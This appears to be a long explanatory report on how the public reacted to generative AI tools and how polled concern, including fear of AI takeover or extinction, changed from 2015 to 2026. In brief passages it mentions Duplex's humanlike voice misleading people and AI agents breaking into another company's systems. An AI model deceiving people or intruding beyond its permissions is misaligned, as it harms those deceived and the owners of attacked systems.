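A Google employee told Bloomberg News that Duplex was comparable to OpenTable, a website for booking restaurant tables, and that nobody worries about OpenTable learning to dupe people. The employee meant this to be reassuring, but the comparison also shows that critics were disturbed by Duplex's voice, which people mistook for a person's, and not by its booking tables, which websites already did more reliably.

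Skill was still necessary for the alarm. The old Siri could not have fooled a receptionist, and Tufekci herself argued that people would need more protection "as digital technologies become better at doing human things". But in both the Duplex and GPT-4o cases, the machine became more humanlike as it became more capable, so the reactions cannot show how much each change contributed. A fairer test would compare Duplex with an equally competent program that sounded like a machine. Google's trials with a robotic voice came close, but restaurant staff who hang up may be annoyed or suspect a scam. Experiments with humanlike robots offer better evidence.

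These reactions had little to do with fear of machines taking power. The angriest critics of Duplex accused Google of dishonesty, and Johansson accused OpenAI of using her likeness. The idea of machines plotting came up only in the BBC reporter's joke. The machines' skill made the deception and the imitation possible, but people objected mainly to how the companies had used it, so skill alone does not explain these reactions.

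## Why did image, video and text generators draw a stronger reaction?

Duplex may have unsettled people because it sounded human. Midjourney, an image generator released in 2022, turns a line of text into a picture and has no voice or personality that anyone could mistake for a person's. People still objected to it, partly because the pictures were good.

### A prize at the Colorado State Fair

In spring 2022 OpenAI began letting artists and researchers try DALL-E 2, which turns a written description into an image. In September, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported that more than 1.5 million people were using it to make over 2 million images a day. On 3 November, *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million people and over 4 million images a day. Two rivals, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, appeared the same year, so millions of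 people had used an image generator before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November.

That August, Jason Allen, who runs a tabletop game company, won a digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he had made in Midjourney. The contest was small. Allen won $300 and, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, beat ten other entrants. Roose (2022), in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren't Happy*, reported that Allen had entered the picture under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", but the two judges did not know that Midjourney was an AI program. They chose a machine's picture over other people's work, and said afterwards that they would have given Allen first place even if they had known.

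Artists on Twitter accused Allen of cheating, and one user wrote of "the death of artistry". Others defended him, arguing that Midjourney was no different from Photoshop. The digital artist RJ Palmer had already complained that the new software was "explicitly trained on current working artists" and threatened their jobs. Roose explained that developers had gathered millions of images from the web and trained the software to produce new ones in the same styles, so artists who posted work online might have helped to train a competitor. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair* quoted the cartoonist Matt Bors, who said that illustrators felt "you've eliminated the need to hire the illustrator".

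Allen sympathised with artists who feared for their work, but thought they should be angry with companies that replaced them. When he told Roose, "A.I. won. Humans lost," he was talking about art, though out of context the remark could pass for a statement about AI takeover. The fair now requires artists to disclose whether they used AI, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year*. Google had also answered critics of Duplex with disclosure, but this does little to help an illustrator who is losing commissions.

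### ChatGPT's launch

ChatGPT drew a much wider reaction. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) lists bans in public schools, national debates about blocking access, and a worldwide call to pause the development of GPT models. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) used a news database to show that the share of Swiss news articles mentioning AI tripled during the boom in generative models. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an analysis of newspaper headlines in which coverage of AI became more frequent and more negative after ChatGPT's launch.

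Social media posts were calmer than the headlines. Miyazaki and colleagues analysed about 3 million English tweets about generative models, posted between January 2019 and March 2023, and found generally positive sentiment, especially when people were just playing with ChatGPT. In *Last Week with ChatGPT*, Tian, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found that most people were neutral and 18.4% were negative. They suggested that fears about jobs and privacy, or a general mistrust of AI, might explain the negative posts. People who enjoy a new program are probably more likely to post about it than people who ignore it, so neither study describes the public as a whole.

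### The Pope's coat

On 24 March 2023 Pablo Xavier, a construction worker from the Chicago area, used Midjourney to make a picture of Pope Francis in a white designer puffer coat. He posted it to a Facebook group for AI art and then to Reddit, according to My Modern Met's *Photo of Pope Francis Wearing a Stylish Puffer Jacket*, and by the next day it was spreading widely. Xavier had meant it as a joke, and he found it "definitely scary" that people took it for a real photograph without questioning it.

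Mahadevan (2023), who teaches people to spot misinformation for a living, was also fooled by the AI picture of the Pope, as were nearly half of the 240,000 people who answered a poll by Hank Green, a science presenter. The Pope's hands were mangled, a well-known sign of an AI image at the time, but Mahadevan had scrolled past without noticing. He thought the picture fooled people because popes often dress grandly, the joke was harmless, and nobody had a political reason to check it. Fake AI pictures of Donald Trump's arrest had circulated a week earlier and fooled fewer people.

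Midjourney's skill was therefore only part of the reason people believed the picture. Mahadevan thought conspiracy theories, misleadingly presented videos and "stupid memes" were a greater threat than AI images, and he expected fact-checkers to cope.

### Why a picture impresses people more than a reply

Luger and Sellen's interviewees had to use Siri for a while before they could judge it, but anyone can see at a glance that a generated picture is striking, even without having used the program that made it. OpenAI presented its video generator Sora on X on 15 February 2024, before the public could use it, and the post had received 94.3 million views when researchers recorded its figures.

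People saw only the videos that OpenAI had chosen to show them. Midjourney produced more than 900 images for Allen, and Smithsonian magazine reported that he picked three, adjusted them in Photoshop, and sharpened them with another program. He spent about 80 hours on the work, and visitors to the fair saw none of the images he rejected. Even the picture of the Pope was one of a set of four, according to the fact-checking website Snopes, though all four showed him in the coat.

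Voice assistants probably suffer from the opposite selection, because people are more likely to tell a friend that Siri called the wrong person than that it set an alarm correctly. Someone who judges both technologies by what other people pass on may therefore overrate image generators and underrate assistants.

Viewers notice some faults, but only visible ones. Many people commenting on one of OpenAI's Sora videos pointed out that a walking woman's legs kept swapping sides. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans short scenarios about failures of a fictional chatbot called Waso. Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of problems that begin earlier, such as how developers collect their data. Artists seem to be an exception, probably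 because some of the data was their own work.

### What people wrote about Sora

For *Sora is Incredible and Scary*, Zhou, Choudhry and colleagues (2024) studied 292 comments on four popular X posts from February and March 2024. Two posts showed Sora videos, one compared the videos with Midjourney images made from the same prompts, and in the fourth an artist complained that Midjourney had copied her work. The researchers left out comments with little information, such as "this is great", and sorted the rest into themes.

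Commenters worried most about film, art and other creative work. One art student wrote about wasting time on a degree, and another commenter thought that only people at the top of their profession could still make a living. Others objected that OpenAI had trained its models on people's work without permission, that the company was secretive and cared mainly about profit, or that Sora used too much electricity. People also feared that fabricated videos would be used as evidence in court, as pornography showing real people, and as propaganda in the 2024 American election.

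Many commenters were delighted by Sora and looked forward to making films without Hollywood's money. One thanked OpenAI for having "literally democratized cinema". People equally impressed by Sora could therefore draw opposite conclusions from it, depending partly on whether they hoped to use it or expected to compete with it.

Commenters who thought less of Sora's abilities were often less worried about jobs. Some argued that AI would not replace artists because it could only recombine existing work, or because it had no feelings. One expected companies to lay off artists and then rehire them when nobody would pay for "uninspired clip art". These comments fit the skill hypothesis, at least for worries about jobs. However, artists who hope to stay employed also have a motive to believe that Sora is uncreative, so their worry could have caused their low opinion of it.

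In *Sora OpenAI's Prelude*, Hadi Mogavi, Wang and colleagues (2024) found much the same mixture on Reddit. They collected 602 comments from a forum about OpenAI and 745 from one for users of Blender, a 3D graphics program, all from the week after Sora's announcement. Commenters hoped for cheaper advertising for small businesses, faster game development, and educational videos about ancient Egypt. A high-school student who planned to study 3D modelling was "absolutely terrified" that the education would soon be worthless. Another commenter complained that Sora lacked skill, because a professional who needed a particular result would have to depend on luck. Commenters also worried about deepfakes and bias in the training data.

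Neither sample represents the public. The Blender forum has many members whose work Sora might replace, and the artist's post about Midjourney was bound to attract comments about copying, though it supplied only 21 of the 292 comments. Hadi Mogavi and colleagues called their analysis preliminary, and one researcher did the first round of sorting. Both studies predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026, so they cannot show whether fears about fakes grew once such tools were widely used.

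### Artists' livelihoods

The tweets Miyazaki and colleagues studied suggest that artists reacted differently from most other workers. The researchers identified 30 common occupations from users' profiles and compared each one's sentiment with its "AI exposure", a measure of how far AI's abilities overlap with the work. People in more exposed occupations tended to be more positive, the opposite of what we would expect if people fear for their jobs when AI becomes good at them. Many people in these occupations probably already worked with computers and saw the new software as a useful tool.

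Illustrators were exceptionally negative, but their main complaint was that developers had used artists' work unethically to build the software. Skill and training data are hard to separate, because an image generator that had copied their work but produced only unusable images would not have threatened anyone's income. But the complaint about consent would remain even if the software were no better than its users, so artists' anger supports the skill hypothesis less than it first appears to.

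### Creativity and human uniqueness

People thought of painting as essentially human, but few thought the same of setting a timer or finding a train, which software could do before generative models. An AI system that paints can therefore pose an identity threat, a perceived danger to what makes humans distinct or special.

*The AI Effect* (2023), by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, tested how people respond to this kind of threat. They had the idea a few years earlier, when the program AlphaGo was beating the best human players at the board game Go. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they noticed that people discussing the news tended to turn to what AI still could not do.

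The researchers listed 20 human traits. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces. The other ten seemed to belong only to humans, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. To check the list, the researchers asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each trait. People rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared traits and large for the human-only ones.

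In the main experiment, half of the roughly 800 participants read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 traits was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits, such as personality and relationships, as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin had also expected the AI group to rate logic and the other shared traits as less essential, but it did not. Further experiments gave the same result, including one in which participants were simply told that AI was improving. Almost 5,000 people took part in the experiments, according to a summary Santoro and Monin wrote for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists.

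The results suggest that news of AI's progress makes people place more value on whatever AI seems to lack. Some of Sora's critics did this when they wrote that machines have no feelings. But the comparison groups read about other topics or read nothing, so the effect might come from thinking about AI at all rather than from learning of its progress. A group that read about AI's failures would have been a useful comparison. The list of traits also left out artistic creativity, the trait that image generators challenge most directly. And someone who decides that love is more essential to being human is not necessarily afraid of AI.

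Experiments on art are more relevant to the reaction against Midjourney. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 participants, in which people liked the same artwork less, considered it less creative and felt less awe when it was labeled as made by AI. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Since the artwork was the same, its quality cannot explain the difference. A threat to human uniqueness may therefore lower people's opinion of a machine's work. This complicates the skill hypothesis, because the people who feel most threatened might then rate AI's skill low.

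Santoro and Monin ran their studies in the months before ChatGPT's launch, when having feelings was still a safe example of a distinctly human trait. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) later studied people who had been exposed to ChatGPT. According to *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, a summary by the developmental psychologist pilyoung, participants questioned whether the human mind was unique even in its capacity to feel. People may find it harder to emphasise what AI lacks as it appears to gain more human traits.

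### Did these tools make people fear AI takeover?

The reactions give little sign that impressive pictures and videos made the public afraid of AI takeover, though people often assume they did. Zhou and colleagues list concerns about creative work, fakes, human autonomy, privacy, copyright, OpenAI's profit motive and the environment, and Hadi Mogavi and colleagues list a similar range. Neither list includes machines taking control. By "human autonomy", Zhou and colleagues mostly meant the argument over whether automation would leave people with fewer choices of work.

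Concern about fakes extended well beyond artists. In *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 American adults in August 2023. They found that 83.4% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could be used to spread misinformation in the 2024 presidential election, including 44.6% who were very concerned. The question measured fear of misuse, not of AI takeover. It also named the danger, so the figures don't show how many people would have raised it themselves, and it covered AI in general, including written misinformation.

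Image generators might not make people think of takeover. Midjourney can paint well, but it has no more means of governing anyone than Watson did, and a beautiful landscape doesn't suggest that the program will act on its own. Comment sections are also a poor place to look for the fear, because someone who worries about machines taking control may still comment only on what a video shows.

Image and video generators could affect public concern indirectly by raising expectations of future AI. One commenter on Sora wrote that it was now "hard to imagine what AI will be able to do next". Researchers cannot test this effect by counting themes in comments. They would have to show people the videos and then ask what they expect of AI in 20 years.

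### Pictures or language?

Image generators may also have received credit for changing what people thought AI was, when the quality of the images only impressed them and the change came from talking to ChatGPT. Image generators became popular only months before ChatGPT, and language seems a more general skill than drawing. A system that can discuss medicine, write software and argue with its user looks more like a mind than one that makes pictures.

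Image generators were available for months in 2022 before ChatGPT, and the argument about the State Fair took place then, so pictures alone were enough to anger artists. The school bans and the call for a pause came after ChatGPT. Schools had reason to care more about text because pupils hand in essays, and the call for a pause was about GPT models. This is some evidence that language did more than pictures to spread concern beyond the arts.

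The number of tweets also favours language. Miyazaki and colleagues counted English tweets about each tool up to 26 March 2023, after removing likely bots and irrelevant posts:

| Tool | Produces | Release date used by the researchers | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Text | June 2020 | 237,190 |
| DALL-E and DALL-E 2 | Images | January 2021 and July 2022 | 244,373 |
| Midjourney | Images | March 2022 | 350,419 |
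| Craiyon | Images | April 2022 | 34,465 |
| Stable Diffusion | Images | August 2022 | 230,264 |
| ChatGPT | Text | November 2022 | 1,751,065 |
| GPT-4 | Text | March 2023 | 245,174 |

In less than four months, ChatGPT attracted about twice as many tweets as all the image generators in the table combined. Interest in image generators was highest among people in visual occupations, such as design and photography. But GPT-3 could already write fluent text in 2020, and it drew fewer tweets in almost three years than GPT-4 did in 12 days. Language ability was therefore not enough by itself to attract mass attention. ChatGPT was better than GPT-3, and OpenAI had also put it in a chat window that anyone could use.

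Tweet counts measure attention, and people can pay attention to something without fearing it. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024), an analysis of tweets in 14 languages, gives sentiment scores for individual tools, with higher scores being more favourable. In Dutch, the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion scored 0.30 and 0.16, while the language models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.25 and 0.10. In Korean, all four scored between 0.02 and 0.08. In these two languages, at least, neither type of tool was viewed consistently more favourably than the other.

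Surveys of the general public would be better evidence, but their timing is often unsuitable. Baumann and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and a similar number in July and August 2023. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in decision-making rose from 23% to 30%. DALL-E 2, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, ChatGPT and the AI-generated image of the Pope in a puffer coat all appeared between the two surveys, so the rise could be due to any of them or to the news coverage. A third survey in October 2022, when millions of people were using image generators but ChatGPT had not been released, would have helped a great deal to separate the effects of image generators from those of ChatGPT.

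## Did concern rise as AI became more capable?

Concern about AI rose sharply in the United States in the first half of 2023. AI systems became far more capable over the next three years, yet the overall share of concerned Americans hardly changed. This counts against the skill hypothesis, unless people did not notice the progress.

### A jump in 2023, then a plateau

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. It has put much the same question to Americans every year since 2021. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited, with the age groups from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S.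 are increasingly wary of AI* (2026):

| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

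Concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2026, and 14 of those points came between mid-December 2022 and early August 2023. In that time the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%, and the share who were more excited fell from 15% to 10%. Concern has since stayed within two points of 52%, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. In 2021 Pew put a short explanation of AI before the question, which mentioned recognising speech and pictures. It had dropped the explanation by December 2022, so that change cannot account for the jump.

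METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks their progress with the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system can complete about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, have the AI system attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

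METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about two hours for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. Sixteen hours is about 270 times GPT-4's horizon, so the horizon doubled roughly eight times in three years. Over the same period, Pew's figure for public concern went from 52% to 50% and back to 52%.

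The horizon is an imprecise measure. METR gave GPT-4 a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, and it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It considers any value above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that are hard enough. But even from 6.9 minutes, a rise to 16 hours would be about 140-fold. Progress also seems to have accelerated. METR estimates that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 89 days since 2024. Concern was therefore flat in the years when measured skill was growing fastest.

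### Why opinion might have moved only once

Many people may have formed their views of AI when they first encountered generative models. Pew's December 2022 survey began 12 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, when many people had not yet heard of it. *Increased AI Usage Concerns Far More Than It Excites*, a Voicebot article, reported that the share of Americans who had heard at least something about AI rose from 83% in that survey to 90% the following summer. Concern grew most among people most familiar with AI.

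Jason Jones and Steven Skiena surveyed representative samples of American adults in 2021 and 2023 and found that people had also gained confidence in what AI could do, according to Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024). Perceived skill and concern therefore both rose over this period, as the skill hypothesis predicts. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than any comparison with METR's figures, because it concerns what people believed about AI. But Jones and Skiena surveyed different people from Pew, so the surveys can't show whether the people who became more impressed also became more concerned.

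People probably first encountered the software more through news and conversation than by using it. Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) compared American polls from 2021 and 2023 and found that people had become significantly more wary of AI's effect on everyday life, although they reported no more knowledge of AI or daily interactions with it than before.

Pew's measure of concern rose only two points between June 2025 and June 2026, even though millions of Americans must have tried AI for the first time in 2025. NORC (2026), a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that the share of Americans using AI daily in their personal lives grew from 15% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who had never used it for personal purposes fell from roughly half to 38%. If trying a chatbot made people concerned, concern should have risen more. Perhaps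 the new users had already formed an opinion from the news, or perhaps using AI reassured some people and alarmed others.

The form of Pew's question could hide a rise in concern. Someone who went from mildly concerned in 2023 to terrified in 2026 would have given the same answer both times. Respondents also weigh concern against excitement, and a more capable system can increase both. A programmer who now finds AI far more useful and far more threatening might still feel "equally concerned and excited". But the concerned group could have grown much larger, since 37% of adults still felt equally concerned and excited in 2026. The form of the question does not explain why so few of them became more concerned than excited.

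### Would the public notice the progress?

Most people may not have seen much of what METR measured. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or a polite email might have found GPT-4 good enough in 2023 and might notice little difference now. METR also chooses self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success.

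AI has made less progress on some tasks that require judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's time horizon greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He cites internal OpenAI records in which the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. If he is right, AI has improved much less than 270-fold at most real work, so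 the public has not overlooked an improvement of that size.

Some of the newest AI capabilities are also available only inside companies. METR studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that the true rate could be 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, and that the estimate drew on models the company had not released. People can hear about such models in the news but can't try them.

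Still, people seem to have noticed that AI is advancing. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast" and only 8% said "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the reporters he could imagine self-driving trucks running day and night. "Too fast" is partly a judgment about how well governments and companies are coping, so the answers do not measure perceived skill. But people who thought AI had not advanced since 2023 would be unlikely to say it was developing too fast, so lack of awareness is unlikely to fully explain the plateau.

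### Young adults and jobs

The overall share of concerned adults changed little after 2023 because changes in different age groups cancelled out. Between the 2023 and 2026 surveys, the share of adults under 30 who were concerned rose from 42% to 55%, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. The figures for single age groups are less precise than the total, but Pew found that both changes continued over more than one survey.

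Ageing explains little of the fall in concern in the older group. People aged 47 to 49 in 2023 were less concerned than those in their fifties, and by 2026 they had joined the older group. If nobody had changed their mind, this would have lowered the group's figure by only about two points.

The skill hypothesis can explain the rise in concern among young adults, but not the fall among people aged 50 to 64 over the same three years, unless the older group came to see AI as less capable. That is possible, but Pew did not ask about it. More likely, people at different stages of life interpreted the same progress differently. As concern rose among adults under 30, the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026.

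Jobs are one reason for young people to worry about AI. In August 2024, Pew found that 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. By June 2026, 71% did, while only 5% expected more jobs. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, the largest rise of any age group. Many of them are looking for their first permanent job and will be working for most of those 20 years.

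These answers fit the skill hypothesis fairly well, but the 50-to-64 group complicates this too. The share of them expecting fewer jobs rose from 69% to 72% over two years, while their general concern fell from 56% to 47%. Expecting job losses evidently does not always make people more concerned about AI in daily life. Some people in this group may expect to retire before AI can replace them.

Expecting fewer jobs in the country is also different from fearing job loss in one's own household. In June 2026, only about half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

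Other polls also showed a change among young adults. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years, then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. The two years of improvement count against the skill hypothesis, because AI was also advancing quickly then. In the Associated Press poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 or older. In Pew's polling, by contrast, the oldest group was still slightly more concerned than the youngest, but the wide gap of earlier years had nearly closed by 2026.

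### Fear for humanity's future

People can be concerned about AI in daily life without fearing an AI takeover. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October 2026 asked about something closer to takeover, and 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future. The share was about the same in August 2025, even though between the two polls the best models' time horizons grew at least fourfold, judging by METR's figures for GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview, and AI agents broke into another company's systems.

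The level may have been similar even earlier. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). That poll used different wording, and the 2026 figure covers only voters, so these polls do not form a consistent series. Asking whether AI "could" cause a catastrophe may also fail to show a rise in concern, because someone who thought one barely possible in 2025 and likely in 2026 would say yes both times.

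Answers changed more when Reuters and Ipsos asked about AI's effect on society. In September 2026, 39% called it negative, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the pollsters first asked in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The margin of error was three points, so the change since August could be due to chance. Another 11% called the effect positive. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), 35% saw the effect as negative and 10% as positive, while most thought it was mixed.

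News about AI may change people's answers about its effect on society sooner than their answers about humanity's future. The first question prompts them to think about what they have recently seen or read, such as lost jobs and faked videos, while the second mostly measures expectations.

Other surveys from 2026 suggest that general concern may be growing again. The Star reported that 73% of Americans in the June Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% in an earlier poll. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, conducted in the spring, had AI in its top ten for the first time. Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third and fear of it hurting the economy ranked seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). However, a fear can climb a ranking because other fears have faded. Pew conducted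 its latest survey in June, before most of the year's widely reported AI incidents came to light, so its next one may show whether the plateau has ended.

### Monmouth's polls before and after ChatGPT

Monmouth University in New Jersey provides a longer view. Its pollsters asked Americans in spring 2015 and again in January 2023 how worried they were that machines with AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. That is a question about extinction, not about machines taking control. For Monmouth University Poll's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), they telephoned 1,005 adults, and for the Monmouth University Poll (2023) they telephoned 805:

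| Answer | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | 44% | 55% |
| Very worried about it | 16% | 25% |
| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| Thinking machines would hurt quality of life | 54% | 56% |
| AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |

The 11-point rise in worry about human existence is larger than sampling error would normally produce, even with the 2023 poll's margin of 5.7 points. Most of the rise was in the share who were "very worried", and that kind of change would not show up in Pew's three answer options.

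The belief that machines would hurt jobs did not rise in the eight years after 2015, even as AI advanced from the early Siri to ChatGPT. This is surprising because greater skill should matter most directly for jobs. Nearly three-quarters of Americans already expected economic harm in 2015, which left less room for an increase. However, over half of the public could still have become more pessimistic about AI's overall effect, and that pessimism did not increase either.

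The polling firm Cambridge Reports had already asked the question about harm and good in 1987, when 39% said AI would do more harm than good, very close to the figures for 2015 and 2023. But the share expecting more good than harm fell from 20% in 1987 to 9% in 2023. The answers about harm may have changed so little partly because Monmouth asked what would happen "if computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence". Respondents were judging an imagined machine, and the one people imagined in 1987 may have been just as capable as the one they imagined in 2023.

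Monmouth has only two polls, eight years apart, so it is hard to say when worry that AI threatens human existence rose. By January 2023, 60% of Americans had heard of products such as ChatGPT, but Pew had found no increase in everyday concern six weeks earlier. Worry about extinction may therefore have begun rising before the public had seen a capable chatbot, which would suggest a cause other than ChatGPT's skill. The order of the questions may also have contributed, because in 2023 Monmouth's interviewers asked about ChatGPT, AI-written news articles and cheating at school before asking about human existence.

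Greater attention to AI does not explain the rise very well either. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about recent developments grew from 12% to 35%, but Monmouth found in both years that these people were about as worried about AI threatening human existence as people who had heard little or nothing.

Pollsters can also get quite different results by asking about the same fear in different ways. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That is nine points below Monmouth's figure from January, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 in between. Fear probably did not fall that much in three months, so combining the two polls into one trend would misleadingly suggest that a better model had reduced concern.

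### Why a trend cannot show cause

Even if concern had risen exactly in step with capability, that would not prove that one caused the other. AI's measured skill has risen in every year of Pew's series, but so have many other things, including investment in data centres and the number of people using chatbots. The six surveys show only one large jump in concern, so almost anything that changed in early 2023 could explain it. ChatGPT spread and GPT-4 appeared in those months, but schools also banned chatbots, experts called for a pause, and news coverage grew. Some of this happened because AI had become more skilled, but people who read an alarming headline may worry without considering what the software can do.

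The 2026 polls have the same problem. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll came after a summer of AI security incidents and a researcher's public resignation over the risk of extinction. The Straits Times reported that 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. A rise in concern after such events could reflect fear of more capable systems, distrust of the companies, or both.

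A flat trend also doesn't prove that skill has no effect. Better systems might increase worry while familiarity reduces it, leaving overall concern unchanged. Pew's results by age show how easily this can happen, since large changes among young and middle-aged people almost disappeared in the total.

If a survey asked the same people every year how capable they thought AI was and how worried they were about it, researchers could see whether people who became more impressed also became more worried. There would still be some doubt about whether one caused the other, because a frightening news story could raise both a person's opinion of AI's skill and their worry. Only a randomised experiment could rule this out.

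## How many people fear AI takeover, and what do they mean by it?

In polls from autumn 2026, between a third and nearly three-quarters of Americans seemed to fear that AI could end humanity. Differences in wording explain much of that range. Few pollsters asked about AI takeover itself. When Quinnipiac University made people choose, more feared what humans would do with AI than what AI would do by itself.

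### Five polls from September and October 2026

The highest figure came from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reported on 30 September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The pollsters questioned 1,202 people, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

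Two weeks earlier, the London research firm Public First had polled adults online for Politico. In the results printed in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In October, a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

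Two other polls were about control more than survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The Los Angeles Times reported that in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC on what the government should do, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important to keep AI under human control.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
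|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | 30 September (release) | 1,202 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October (release) | Adults on Ipsos' KnowledgePanel | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk |
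| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| AP-NORC | October (release) | US adults | Importance of the government keeping AI under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |

The 40-point gap between Quinnipiac's figure and the one from ABC News and its partners is too large to be sampling error. CBS News gave a margin of error of 2.5 points for its sample, and even a sample of 1,202 has a margin of only about three points. Opinion also did not change that much within a few weeks.

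### What "could", "concerned" and "high risk" measure

The same belief can produce different answers to these questions. In September, the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within the next decade, according to The Straits Times. Suppose a member of the public thinks the chance is 10%. She could tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned and tell Politico that the risk is significant, but she might not tell ABC News that the risk is high, because she thinks humanity will probably survive. She would then count towards the 73% and the 63% but not the 33%.

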